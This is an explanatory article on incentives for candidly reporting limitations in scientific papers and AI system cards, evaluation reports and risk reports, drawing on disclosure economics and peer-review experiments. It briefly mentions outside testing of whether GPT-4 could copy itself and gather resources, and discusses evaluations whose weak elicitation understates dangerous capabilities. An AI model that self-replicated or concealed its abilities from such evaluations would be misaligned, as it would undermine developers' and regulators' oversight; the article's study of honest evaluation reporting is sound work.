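# Incentives to report limitations honestly in science and in AI evaluation reports

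## What counts as an honest report of limitations?

A limitation is a feature of a study, test or system that makes its stated conclusion less certain or less widely applicable. For example, a drug trial may have enrolled only men, or a company may have tested its AI model only in English. Scientists report limitations in their papers, and AI developers report them in the documents they publish alongside their models. The people who know most about the limitations are usually those whose work will look worse if they report them. They may also gain from reporting them, for instance in reputation, and whether they have an incentive to be candid or to keep quiet depends on the balance of gain and loss.

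Candid disclosure means reporting the limitations one knows of, specifically enough for a reader to see how they change the conclusion. It is easy to confuse with finding a flaw or fixing it. A company can find and repair a dangerous flaw without telling anyone outside, or it can publish a full description of the flaw and release the product unchanged.

### Papers and peer review

In science, these admissions usually appear in the limitations section, near the end of a paper, where the authors describe their study's weaknesses. They write it before submitting the paper to a journal or conference, so its first readers are peer reviewers. These are a few other researchers in the field, usually anonymous and unpaid, who criticise the manuscript and advise the editor to accept it, reject it or ask for changes. They seldom repeat the experiment, so they normally miss flaws that aren't apparent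 from the manuscript. Other scientists can try to reproduce the result after publication, which is a stronger check but slow and expensive. Many authors therefore fear that the flaws they list will count against them when the editor decides whether to accept the paper.

In *REAL ML*, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) noted that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* advises authors to address limitations in their discussion, but cited a survey in which only one of the 25 most-cited scientific journals encouraged this. They knew of no major machine learning venue that required a limitations section at the time. The 30 researchers they interviewed or surveyed in and around the field did not agree on what a limitation is. Some held that all research has limitations, while others saw them as a sign of bad research and were reluctant to point them out.

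A limitations section may not help the reader much. Smith and colleagues borrow a classification from Lingard and Watling, who found that authors write about limitations in three ways. Some confess them and beg the reviewers' forgiveness, some raise a limitation only to dismiss it, and some reflect on how the uncertainty affects their claims. Only reflection gives readers what they need, and the other two approaches are common.

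### From model cards to system cards

AI developers later took up a comparable form, which began as a record of one or two pages. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that anyone releasing a machine-learning model should attach such a record. Their model card has nine sections, from basic details and intended uses through test data and results to caveats and recommendations. They wanted developers to break the results down by group, because an average can hide a failure. One of their two example cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, reports two limitations that a buyer could act on. The program wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than it did other groups, and the test data did not record race or skin type, which earlier research had linked to errors.

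Mitchell and colleagues hoped that developers would see an advantage in this, since better-informed users could pick the model that suited them. They acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, deliberate or not. They also recommended third-party audits.

Reporting moved from models to systems in 2022. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) proposed a "System Card" that would show how the parts of a product work together. Their employer, Meta, published a pilot on how Instagram ranks posts. In *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), Meta argued that one image classifier may do quite different jobs in a filter for harmful content and in a recommender, so describing the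 classifier alone leaves out much of what matters to users. Meta conceded that such cards go out of date as the systems change and that too much detail could help attackers.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used the name "system card" for a different sort of document. It published one for its image generator DALL·E 2, which OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to, and then, in 2023, the *GPT-4 System Card* for its language model GPT-4. A footnote in the GPT-4 card credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration. The card was 60 pages long, according to *GPT-4*, a reader's post on the forum LessWrong. The focus had also shifted from accuracy across groups of people to safety. OpenAI examined twelve areas of risk, including false statements, privacy, cyberattacks and weapons, and described safeguards outside the model, such as usage policies and monitoring. OpenAI warned that the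 card was not comprehensive and that it had cherry-picked the examples.

The term "system card" now means the document a developer publishes with an AI model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards, though some developers still call it a model card. The developer's own staff write it, and customers, journalists, researchers and regulators read it. Outsiders can check only some of it by testing the released model. Much of what OpenAI wrote about GPT-4's risks, for example, concerned an early version with few safeguards, which ordinary users never had. Because the card comes out with the model, the developer has already decided to release the model by the time the card is published, but the card can still help customers decide whether to use the model and regulators decide whether to step in.

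### Evaluation reports and risk reports

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, and an evaluation report describes how the testers ran it and what they found. The developer's staff or an outside evaluator may write the report. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, early access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI published the conclusion, that GPT-4 probably could not yet do this, in its system card. A developer can get the results of such a test before release, while it can still change its plans.

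Other evaluation reports are not tied to product releases. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that has tested models for several developers, reported on the pace of work inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, after analysing internal data over about 11 weeks. Few people can check such a report. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

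A risk report is more of an argument, in which a developer gives its reasoning and evidence about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets out how the company will produce one. Its specialists draft the report and colleagues criticise it. Then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve it and decide whether the assessment is adequate. The same two people make the resulting decisions about development and release.

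The public gets a version with every redaction marked, while at least 200 employees see the full text. Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside review. It commits to an outside review when the report both covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. A trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency but observed that they still largely rely on self-reporting.

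Risk reports also follow a different schedule from system cards. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, regardless of model releases, so a report may appear well after customers have begun using a model it covers. The company promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already publicly assessed.

### Four ways to fall short

The same four faults can turn up in any of these documents. An invented example shows how they differ.

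Suppose a developer tests a new model on 200 multiple-choice questions about making dangerous pathogens. Its policy calls for extra safeguards if the model scores 60% or more. The model gets 80 questions right, which is 40%. But the elicitation, meaning the testers' effort to get the model to show its full ability, is weak. They give the model only one attempt at each question and no chance to write out its reasoning before answering.

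A report may omit a flaw because the developer never looked for it. Suppose a team writes, "The model scored 40%, below our 60% line," without having considered whether the model would do better under other conditions. A reader would take the 40% as a measure of what the model knows, when it only measures what the model produced when prompted in one unhelpful way.

Or the developer may have found the flaw and omitted it. Suppose one tester reran 50 of the questions, chosen at random, and let the model reason first. It got 31 right (62%), up from 20 on the same 50 questions before. The team leaves the rerun out and prints the same sentence about 40%. The reader now makes a second mistake, assuming that the developer has no evidence against its own figure. The reader can't tell from the report whether the developer knew about the flaw. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US agency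 that advises the president on telecommunications policy, describes the same problem with real model and system cards, whose contents vary so much that readers struggle to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns".

The developer may state the flaw too vaguely to be useful: "Elicitation was limited, and the results may not fully reflect the model's capabilities." This is true, but it would be true of almost any evaluation, so an experienced reader will pass over it and keep relying on the 40% figure, wrongly inferring that the team is being careful about a small, unmeasured effect. In fact, the team has measured the effect, and it is large enough to move the result across the line.

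Finally, the developer may state the flaw but leave it out of the conclusion. An appendix reports the rerun in full, with a result of 31 out of 50, but the summary on the first page reads, "The model falls below our threshold and needs no extra safeguards." Readers who see only the summary will believe there is a margin of 20 percentage points. Those who reach the appendix may well assume that the team had a reason for setting the rerun aside, although nobody did.

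A candid version might run as follows:

> The model scored 40% (80 of 200) when it had to answer at once. We let it reason first on 50 of those questions, chosen at random, and its score on them rose from 40% to 62%. With so few questions, its true score with reasoning could be anywhere from about 48% to 75%. We did not have time to repeat the whole test, so we do not know whether the model falls below our 60% threshold.

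The sample paragraph is several times as long as the deficient statements, but at five sentences it would still fit on the first page. It also covers the four steps that Smith and colleagues take from a guide for medical researchers by Ross and Zaidi: saying where in the study the limitation arises, explaining its likely effect, naming the alternative and why the authors did not choose it, and describing what they did to reduce the harm. The last sentence matters most because that is where the limitation changes the conclusion. The developer could still publish this paragraph and release the model without adding the safeguards, but that is a separate matter from whether the report is honest.

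Real disclosures rarely fit a single category. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its scaling policy and reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step and taking the best of several attempts. The company wrote that an internal report had disclosed the gaps and that it had begun to track them. It believed the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. Readers of the notice learn that any error probably made the scores too low. But the notice doesn't identify the evaluations or estimate how far the scores might have moved, so readers have to take the company's judgment of the risk on trust.

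METR's caveats about its Anthropic findings were more usable because each gave a direction of error and a reason for it. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned it might be overstating the speed-up, because the gains might be confined to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, or because Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

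Never having looked fits less well with the other three faults, because nobody can disclose what they do not know. Smith and colleagues found that junior researchers in particular had trouble recognising the limitations of their own work. But people often know what they have not tried. One researcher in the study had tested a model only on Western music and knew that this narrowed the claim. Several others wanted authors to state such "known unknowns". Some objected strongly, and one compared speculative warnings to the advice that pregnant women received for decades about dangers nobody had tested. That objection is fair when applied to guesses about remote harms, but much weaker when applied to a plain statement that the testers did not let the model reason before it answered.

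### Why counting limitations misleads

Counting the limitations that authors mention can miss differences in candour, although it is quick and two people will mostly get the same number. In the invented example, the count is zero both for the team that never looked and for the team that hid its rerun. It is one for the vague version, the version that buried the rerun in an appendix, and the candid version.

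The number of limitations a paper reports also depends on things that have little to do with candour. One researcher interviewed by Smith and colleagues would include three or four per paper, partly for practical reasons and partly to avoid admitting too many to reviewers. Where researchers do this, the count reflects their habit. Page limits distort the count further. Interviewees did not know whether to discuss their most important limitation in depth or mention several in passing, which would produce a higher count. A count also gives a fatal flaw the same weight as a trivial one. One interviewee reported that machine-learning colleagues kept asking for a "Richter scale" of severity so that they would know which limitation to put first.

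Counting limitations is also a poor way to compare documents. A 60-page card has room for many more caveats than a two-page one. A long list may reflect diligence or poor work, since a team that tests thoroughly will find more flaws than one that barely tests, and a badly designed study has more flaws to report than a good one.

It is more informative to ask whether a reader can tell from each limitation which way the result is likely to be wrong and roughly by how much, and whether the summary takes the limitation into account. That requires judgement, and careful readers will sometimes disagree. Readers still cannot distinguish a team that never looked for a problem from one that hid a rerun if both printed the same sentence. To tell them apart, someone outside each team has to find out what its members knew.

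## When does it pay to admit a flaw?

Economists faced the same problem in studying what sellers tell buyers. A seller usually knows more about a product than the buyer does, and a buyer who hears nothing about its faults has to decide what the silence means. In the early 1980s, two economists argued that buyers' suspicion could push sellers to disclose faults even if no law required it. Later work showed that this argument easily fails.

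### Unravelling

Suppose many sellers each have one item to sell. Its quality is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. An item of quality 100 has no flaws, and one of quality 60 has flaws that take 40 off its value. Sellers know their item's quality and can prove it at no cost. They can stay silent, but they cannot lie.

If nobody reveals anything, buyers pay the average, which is 50. Every seller above 50 then does better by revealing. That includes the seller at 60, who has to admit to flaws worth 40 but still gets 10 more than by staying silent. Buyers can then work out that the silent sellers all have items between 0 and 50, so they pay them only 25. Everyone between 25 and 50 then reveals as well, and the price for silent sellers drops to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on. In the end only a seller with quality 0 has nothing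 to gain by revealing it.

Economists call this unravelling. Real sellers don't need to go through the rounds one by one, because they can foresee the outcome. Suppose all sellers below some quality *t* stay silent. Each then gets *t*/2, the average quality of that group. But a seller just below *t* could get almost *t* by revealing its quality, so the arrangement is stable only if *t* is 0.

Sellers have reason to admit a flaw if buyers would otherwise assume something worse. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, made this argument for sellers who all know how good their products are. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, concluded that buyers will treat any product information a salesman withholds as unfavourable. Neither result depends on sellers being honest by nature.

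### When disclosure has a cost

Now suppose that revealing costs 10. The seller might have to pay a laboratory to certify the result, or the details might help a competitor. Sellers of quality *t* get *t* − 10 if they reveal and the average of the silent group, *t*/2, if they do not. The seller who is exactly indifferent marks the boundary:

*t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t*/2 = 10 and *t* = 20.

Sellers below 20 stay silent, and buyers correctly value silence at 10. A seller of quality 18 would net only 8 by revealing, so it is cheaper to let buyers think the item is worse than it is. A seller of quality 30 would net 20 and therefore reveals. The rounds of reasoning start out much as before but stop early:

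| Round | Silent sellers, free disclosure | Value of silence | Silent sellers, disclosure costs 10 | Value of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 to 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 to 50 | 25 | 0 to 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 0 to 25 | 12.5 | 0 to 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 to 12.5 | 6.25 | 0 to 30 | 15 |
| End | only 0 | 0 | 0 to 20 | 10 |

The boundary between disclosure and silence is always twice the cost of disclosing. At a cost of 25, sellers in the bottom half of the market disclose nothing, and at 50 nobody gains by disclosing.

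The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia published a model of this kind in 1983, in which managers decide whether to release information that would move their company's share price. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015), a set of slides on the model, attributes the managers' silence to the cost of disclosing. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) adds Verrecchia's later result that managers with more precise information stay silent less often because withholding it hurts them more.

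When disclosure has a cost, sellers therefore withhold the worst news, even if it costs no more to reveal than good news. The cost also gives them a respectable reason to stay silent. An AI developer may fear that describing a weakness in detail would help attackers, but a reader who believes this still learns nothing about how bad the weakness is.

### When some sellers have nothing to reveal

Potential harm to the business does not explain every decision to withhold information. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) examined why managers are reluctant to release information, such as annual earnings forecasts, that would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. He contrasted it with proprietary information, whose release could damage the business. One explanation is that outsiders do not know whether the manager has the information.

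Suppose disclosure is free again, but 100 of 200 sellers do not know the quality of their items and cannot prove this. They have to stay silent, and their items average 50. The other 100 sellers know the quality of their items, which are spread evenly along the scale, one for each point. So *t* of these items fall below *t*, and those average *t*/2.

If the informed sellers below *t* hide, the silent group has 100 + *t* members, and the total quality of their items is 100 × 50 + *t* × *t*/2. Buyers pay the average:

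Value of silence = (5,000 + *t*²/2) / (100 + *t*).

The informed seller at the boundary gets *t* by revealing and this average by hiding. Setting the two equal and multiplying out gives:

5,000 + *t*²/2 = 100*t* + *t*²

*t*² + 200*t* = 10,000

(*t* + 100)² = 20,000

*t* = √20,000 − 100 ≈ 41.4.

Informed sellers whose quality is below about 41.4 keep quiet. Unravelling does not start again, because a seller of quality 35 who spoke up would get 35 instead of 41.4. Buyers pay about 41.4 to every silent seller, whether the seller is hiding low quality or doesn't know the quality. The hiders' items average 20.7 and the uninformed sellers' items average 50, but buyers still pay what the items are worth on average, because the overpayment to the first group equals, in total, the underpayment to the second.

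Even a few uninformed sellers make it easier for others to hide what they know. If only one seller in ten lacks information, the same calculation puts the boundary at about 24. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* concludes that buyers would be wrong to treat every silent seller as a concealer, and that concealers benefit from this.

The same happens when a paper or evaluation report does not mention a flaw. A fair-minded reader allows for the chance that the team never looked for one, so a team that is hiding a flaw also gets the benefit of the doubt.

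### Are readers suspicious enough?

The argument so far assumes that buyers reason perfectly. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which real people played a simple game. The sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or left the report blank. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones. Reporting was free, and receivers knew that the sender had seen a number. If receivers had treated a blank as a 1, every sender with a higher number would have had reason to report it.

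Senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. They withheld more when they expected receivers to guess high, and on average their expectations were right. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of a blank report. Suppose a receiver guesses 3, the middle of the range, whenever the report is blank. Senders with a 1 or a 2 will then withhold their numbers, and the receiver's guess will be too high by 1.5 on average.

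A few trusting buyers would also stop unravelling in the market described earlier. Suppose half the buyers think a silent seller's item is worth 50, while the other half reason correctly and offer *t*/2. A seller who is equally likely to meet either kind expects (50 + *t*/2)/2 from staying silent. Setting that equal to *t* gives a boundary of 33.3, even though disclosure is free and every seller is informed. Sellers below the boundary do better by staying silent, and the trusting buyers overpay them.

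*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* attributes the receivers' mistake to not asking why they are seeing this information and not something else. That question was unusually easy in the laboratory, since a blank report was obvious and the receiver knew exactly what was missing. Journal reviewers and safety researchers have more training than the average participant, but the omissions in the documents they read are much harder to spot.

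Forcing people to report does not remove the problem. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2022) required senders to tell the truth but let them choose how complicated to make the report. A sender could give the number plainly or as a string of numbers for the receiver to add up. Senders chose complexity more than half the time, and they benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes with the complicated reports. The invented developer did something similar when it reported everything but put its damaging rerun in an appendix, where a reader would need enough time to find it.

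People can also comply with a disclosure rule without informing anyone by being vague. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann used a model and an experiment to study senders who had some freedom in how precisely they disclosed information. Rules that imposed precision improved the flow of information and left naive receivers better off. The researchers suggest that this applies to research findings as well as product information. On that evidence, a rule that only requires people to report limitations will help inexperienced readers less than one that requires the direction and size of the likely error.

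### The incentive not to test

In the market above, half the sellers happened to be ignorant. In practice, sellers often choose whether to find out, and a duty to disclose what they know can affect that choice.

Suppose the ignorant sellers are those who decided a test was too expensive. When disclosure is voluntary, a seller who does not test gets 41.4. A seller who tests has a 41.4% chance of a result below the boundary, which they can hide and still get 41.4. Otherwise they show the result and get 70.7 on average. Overall, a seller who tests averages about 58.6, which is about 17 more than one who does not, so a seller would pay up to about 17 for a test.

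If a law requires sellers to reveal every test result, buyers can infer that a silent seller has not tested, so they pay 50. A seller who tests also gets 50 on average, since good and bad results cancel out. The test, which was worth 17 to the seller without the law, is now worth nothing. No seller will pay for one, so sellers all obey the law but have no results to disclose.

In this market, society loses nothing when sellers don't test, because every item finds a buyer anyway and testing only moved money from some sellers to others. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) distinguishes such "mere foreknowledge" from information that can raise the value of the item. The paper concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable.

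The conclusion changes if the information would lead some people not to buy. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives an example in which a product provides a benefit of 5 to 90% of consumers and 7 to the rest. The harm it causes is either 4, with a probability of 80%, or 6, with a probability of 20%. Without a test, the expected harm is 4.4, so it makes sense for everyone to have the product. If a test showed that the harm was 6, each member of the larger group would avoid a net loss of 1 by going without the product. Averaged over all consumers and both outcomes, the information is worth 0.18 per person.

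In Polinsky and Shavell's main model, firms decide whether to pay for such information and can adjust their prices to what they learn. Testing therefore has some value to a firm even when it must publish the result. The value is lower than under voluntary disclosure because the firm can no longer hide a bad result, and a firm that does not test no longer suffers from buyers' suspicion. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a firm with a duty to disclose gains exactly half of what the information is worth to society, so it will skip some tests that are worth their cost.

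Either rule can be better. A duty to disclose gives buyers every result that exists, while voluntary disclosure leads to more testing and so more good results for firms to publish. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which rule is better. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* similarly finds that when owners know something about their property before they investigate it, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal outcome and voluntary disclosure is sometimes better.

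The case for voluntary disclosure is weaker for a reader who mainly wants to learn about serious flaws. The extra tests find some, but the firm withholds those results. Private testing also has an advantage that Polinsky and Shavell's model leaves out, because a firm may quietly fix the flaws it finds. In the model, firms decide how carefully to make the product before they learn how harmful it is, so a test can change the price and the sales but not the design.

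One remedy is to require testing as well as disclosure. If a government could perfectly control what firms investigate, requiring them to publish the results would not discourage them from investigating. Regulators rarely know enough to do this. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American rules made bicycle manufacturers test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke was poisonous. A manufacturer could meet either rule without learning about these other dangers.

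Strict liability changes the incentive more directly by making a firm compensate anyone its product harms, however careful the firm was. Polinsky and Shavell show that fully compensated buyers have no reason to care about the risk, so the firm gains nothing by hiding it. If buyers can reduce the harm themselves, for instance by taking a drug only with meals, the firm has a reason to warn them of even a severe risk. The result depends on victims being able to collect compensation, which is difficult when the harm is hard to trace or exceeds what the firm can pay.

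### "We looked and found no problem"

Unravelling works only if readers can verify what they are told and know what else the writer could have disclosed. The experiments suggest that many people also need repeated dealings, with feedback, before they become suspicious enough of silence. All of these conditions are harder to meet when a team states that it looked for a problem and found none.

Verification is the biggest problem. A developer can prove that a flaw exists by publishing the steps that trigger it, which anyone with access to the model can try. It is much harder to prove that a search found nothing, because part of the claim is about what the staff do not know. The developer in the invented example could show complete records of the run that scored 40%, but those records would not prove that nobody had made another run and scored 62%. Polinsky and Shavell faced the same problem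 in their model, where firms that had not tested would have liked an auditor to certify that they had not. They assumed that no private auditor could establish this, although a state might, since it can compel testimony under oath and demand documents.

Most readers also do not know what the team could have disclosed. In the laboratory game, a receiver who got a blank report knew that a number was missing. But "We found no problem" looks like a disclosure, so even a suspicious reader may not notice a gap without knowing which tests a competent team would have run and how hard it would have tried.

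The reliability of a clean report can depend heavily on how hard the team looked for flaws. If 20 out of 100 products have a serious flaw, a thorough test that catches 90% of such flaws will find 18. If every firm reports honestly, the other 82 products get a clean report, and 2 of those (about 2%) are flawed. A weak test that catches 30% will find only 6, so with the same honesty 94 products get a clean report, and 14 of those (about 15%) are flawed. If firms conceal whatever they find, all 100 products get a clean report and 20% are flawed, which is no better than having no report.

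The same sentence can thus leave a risk of 2%, 15% or 20%. A duty to disclose also doesn't remove the temptation to use a weaker test. A firm has an 82% chance of being able to publish a clean report without lying if it uses the thorough test, and a 94% chance if it uses the weak one. Unless readers can judge the strength of a test, a firm that spends more on testing is more likely to get bad news and gets no extra credit for good news.

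A developer that expects to deal with the same users again has a reason to admit flaws they would notice themselves. If a translation program garbles every tenth sentence, its users will soon discover that a report listing no flaws was wrong, and they will trust the next one less. But a weakness that only a skilled attacker could exploit may stay hidden for years. When it does come out, the developer can reply that its testing missed the problem. That may well be true, and outsiders would need the original test records to find out.

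## Do reviewers and readers punish scientists who admit limitations?

In the markets described above, sellers gain by admitting a flaw when buyers would otherwise assume something worse. A scientist has two kinds of buyer. An editor and a few reviewers decide whether a given journal or conference accepts the paper, and then other scientists and the public decide whether to believe it. Researchers have tested how readers respond to candour, but they know much less about how reviewers and editors respond.

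### What authors fear

More than half of the 30 researchers in Smith and colleagues' study mentioned the fear that disclosing limitations would make rejection more likely. One said reviewers could reject a paper for mentioning too many limitations or too few. This researcher deliberately listed only some of the limitations they knew, to avoid giving reviewers "fuel" to "trash their paper". Another thought disclosure was important but worried a long list would make the work look less valuable. Two early-career researchers said their advisers had told them they were pointing out too many limitations.

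The fear also influenced which limitations they reported. One participant left out some limitations that could harm society, on the grounds that other machine-learning papers didn't discuss such things. Another said reviewers prefer work that applies widely, so authors want to overstate how widely theirs applies, "even if it isn't necessarily true".

The 20 machine-learning researchers in the main round of interviews had all reviewed papers as well as written them. But they described what they expected reviewers to do, and Smith and colleagues did not observe any reviewing. Smith and colleagues also suspected that their volunteers were more open about limitations than most of the field, so the fear of being punished for admitting them may be more common than the interviews suggest. The fear also exists outside machine learning. Smith and colleagues cite Puhan and colleagues, who wrote that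 biomedical researchers perceive a "transparency threshold" beyond which the chance of acceptance falls, perhaps to zero.

Authors can't easily learn from experience whether admitting limitations hurts a paper's chances. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge some of the same submissions independently. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) recounts that each committee would have rejected roughly half of the papers the other accepted. An author whose candid paper is rejected may blame the limitations section, even though a second committee might have accepted the same text.

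### How reviewers treat unwelcome results

The best-known experiments on reviewers concern null results. A study has a null result when it finds no clear effect, for instance when patients on a new drug do no better than patients on the old one.

Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010), in *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*, wrote two versions of a fictitious report on a medical trial. Both had the same methods section, but one reported that the treatment worked better and the other reported no difference. Two orthopaedic journals sent one or the other to 238 reviewers, and 210 returned a review. Reviewers recommended the positive version for publication 97.3% of the time and the null version 80.0% of the time. They also gave the methods section a lower average score in the null version (7.53 against 8.24).

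The researchers had planted the same errors in both versions. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the null version and 0.41 in the positive one. They seem to have read more critically when they did not like the result. An average of 0.41 means that at least 59% of those who read the positive version found no errors, which matters to an author wondering whether a reviewer would notice a flaw the author didn't point out.

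Economists show a similar bias. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2024), in *The Null Result Penalty*, asked about 480 academic economists to judge short descriptions of studies. Each description reported either a large effect or none, with the sample size and the precision of the estimate kept the same. The economists put the chance of publication about 14 percentage points lower for a null result. They also rated those studies as lower in quality and less precisely estimated. The penalty was about the same size among journal editors as among doctoral students. The papers were hypothetical, so the 14 points measure what economists expect of journals, along with their own opinion of the work.

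A null result is different from an admitted flaw, because even a large, careful trial can find no benefit. The two experiments show that reviewers mark down null results even when nothing is wrong with the study, so they would probably count an admitted flaw against a study too. But admitting a flaw also gives some evidence that an author is careful and honest, which a null result does not. The experiments therefore cannot show whether an admission would help or hurt on balance.

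### What readers make of self-criticism

Outside peer review, the evidence is more encouraging. *No Harm in Being Self-Corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports two experiments in which a total of 702 members of the public read about researchers who either criticised their own work and said they would reform it, or did not. Participants found the self-critical researchers more trustworthy and credible, and were more willing to engage further with the science.

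The second experiment suggested that this was largely because people thought less of researchers who offered no self-criticism. Unravelling depends on a similar suspicion of silence, but these participants were reading about a field's problems, which gave them a reason to expect some self-criticism. People also thought better of researchers who promised reforms and worse of those who rejected them, regardless of how much self-criticism the researchers offered.

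*Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (Ebersole, Axt and Nosek, 2016) surveyed 4,786 American adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 researchers about imaginary scientists whose findings other teams had tried to repeat. Respondents cared more about how a scientist pursued the truth and responded to the new evidence than about whether the original finding had been correct. They also preferred a scientist with boring but certain results to one with exciting but uncertain results. Yet the researchers believed that the scientist with exciting results would get more of the rewards. People who admire candour in a colleague may therefore still expect journals and employers to reward exciting results, and may write their own papers accordingly.

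Surveys record what people say about strangers when they have nothing at stake. Citations are a better sign of what scientists do, since they show whose work others choose to build on. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) examined citations to scientists' earlier papers after a journal retracted one of their papers, which means withdrawing it because readers can no longer rely on it. Compared with closely matched papers by other people, the earlier papers received an average of 6.9% fewer citations a year after the retraction. For a scientist with 30 earlier papers that each attract five citations a year, that would mean losing about ten citations annually. The loss disappeared when the authors had reported the error themselves.

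This is the strongest evidence that reporting one's own errors can protect a career, but authors choose whether to report them. A team that invented its data is unlikely to turn itself in, so the self-reported cases probably include a larger share of honest mistakes. Part of the difference may therefore be a penalty for fraud, which honest authors would have escaped even if someone else had reported their error. The finding also concerns papers that had already passed review, so it supports reporting an error found in a published paper but offers little guidance on what to disclose in a new submission.

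One randomised trial directly tested how limitations sections affect readers, though not reviewers. In *Impact of Adding a Limitations Section to Abstracts of Systematic Reviews on Readers' Interpretation*, Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014) prepared 30 abstracts of medical reviews that pool earlier studies, each with and without a limitations section, and had 300 researchers each read one version. Those who read about the limitations were about as confident in the results as those who didn't. This is somewhat reassuring for authors. But if the limitations were worth reporting, they should have made at least some readers less confident. Readers may have hardly taken them into account, which would explain why they didn't punish authors for admitting them.

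### The missing test on reviewers

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether stating limitations changes reviewers' scores or a paper's chance of acceptance, even though some machine-learning conferences now publish their reviews. Smith and colleagues wrote in 2022 that research was still needed on how reviewers would respond to more openness.

The largest body of such data comes from ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes reviews of both rejected and accepted papers. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) analysed 28,358 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. They examined factors including submission timing, authors' replies to reviewers, writing style and the number of tables, but not whether authors stated limitations.

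Two of their results bear on the question indirectly. Papers that came with code, data or other supplementary material had an acceptance rate of about 44%, compared with 33% for the rest. Sharing code makes it easier for others to find mistakes, so at least one kind of openness is associated with acceptance. But this may simply be because well-resourced teams are more likely both to share code and to write good papers. The other result gives some support to the researcher who did not want to hand reviewers "fuel". Among papers with middling scores, reviewers' comments strongly predicted the outcome. The conference accepted 35.4% of those with mostly positive comments but only 18.8% of those with mostly negative ones. If an admitted limitation turns one reviewer's comments negative, it could considerably reduce a borderline paper's chance of acceptance.

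Simply comparing ICLR papers with and without a limitations section would not show whether reviewers punish candour. Weak papers have more limitations to report, which would make candour look harmful. Konan and colleagues also note that the anonymous versions available for most years can include revisions that authors made during review. A limitations paragraph may therefore be there because a reviewer demanded it, and authors who comply may then do better, which would make candour look helpful.

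While doing other work, Konan and colleagues came close to testing experimentally whether admitting limitations hurts a paper's chances. They trained a model called PaperScorer to predict from a paper alone whether ICLR would accept it. Its best version was right 68% of the time on a test set in which half the papers had been accepted. They then had an AI agent rewrite sections of 30 accepted papers to which the model gave a 45% to 50% chance, without changing any numbers. One type of edit, called calibration, toned down claims and acknowledged weaknesses. In the introduction, methods, experiments and discussion, other types of edit raised the predicted chance most, such as making the narrative clearer in the discussion. But because calibration also tones down claims, its effect would not show what admitting weaknesses does on its own. PaperScorer and the other models they tested were also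 little better than chance on papers with middling reviewer scores, where an admission seems most likely to change the decision.

A conference could test whether reviewers punish admitted limitations by removing the limitations section from a random half of its submissions before review and comparing the decisions. If including the section cut acceptance from 39% to 34%, the experiment would need about 1,450 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. ICLR made decisions on 13,763 submissions in 2026, so a single conference would be large enough. The conference would have to persuade authors to accept the risk, and a reviewer might wrongly blame them for omitting something that the organisers had removed. Emerson's method avoids both problems by using a fictitious paper, though reviewers would then spend time on work that does not exist.

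### When the reviewer is a language model

Some reviewers now get help from language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Konan and colleagues cite an estimate that language models had substantially edited up to 17% of reviews. The workload makes such help attractive. ICLR's 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for the 2026 conference, or a little over four each. The organisers reported that the use of language models in reviewing was growing.

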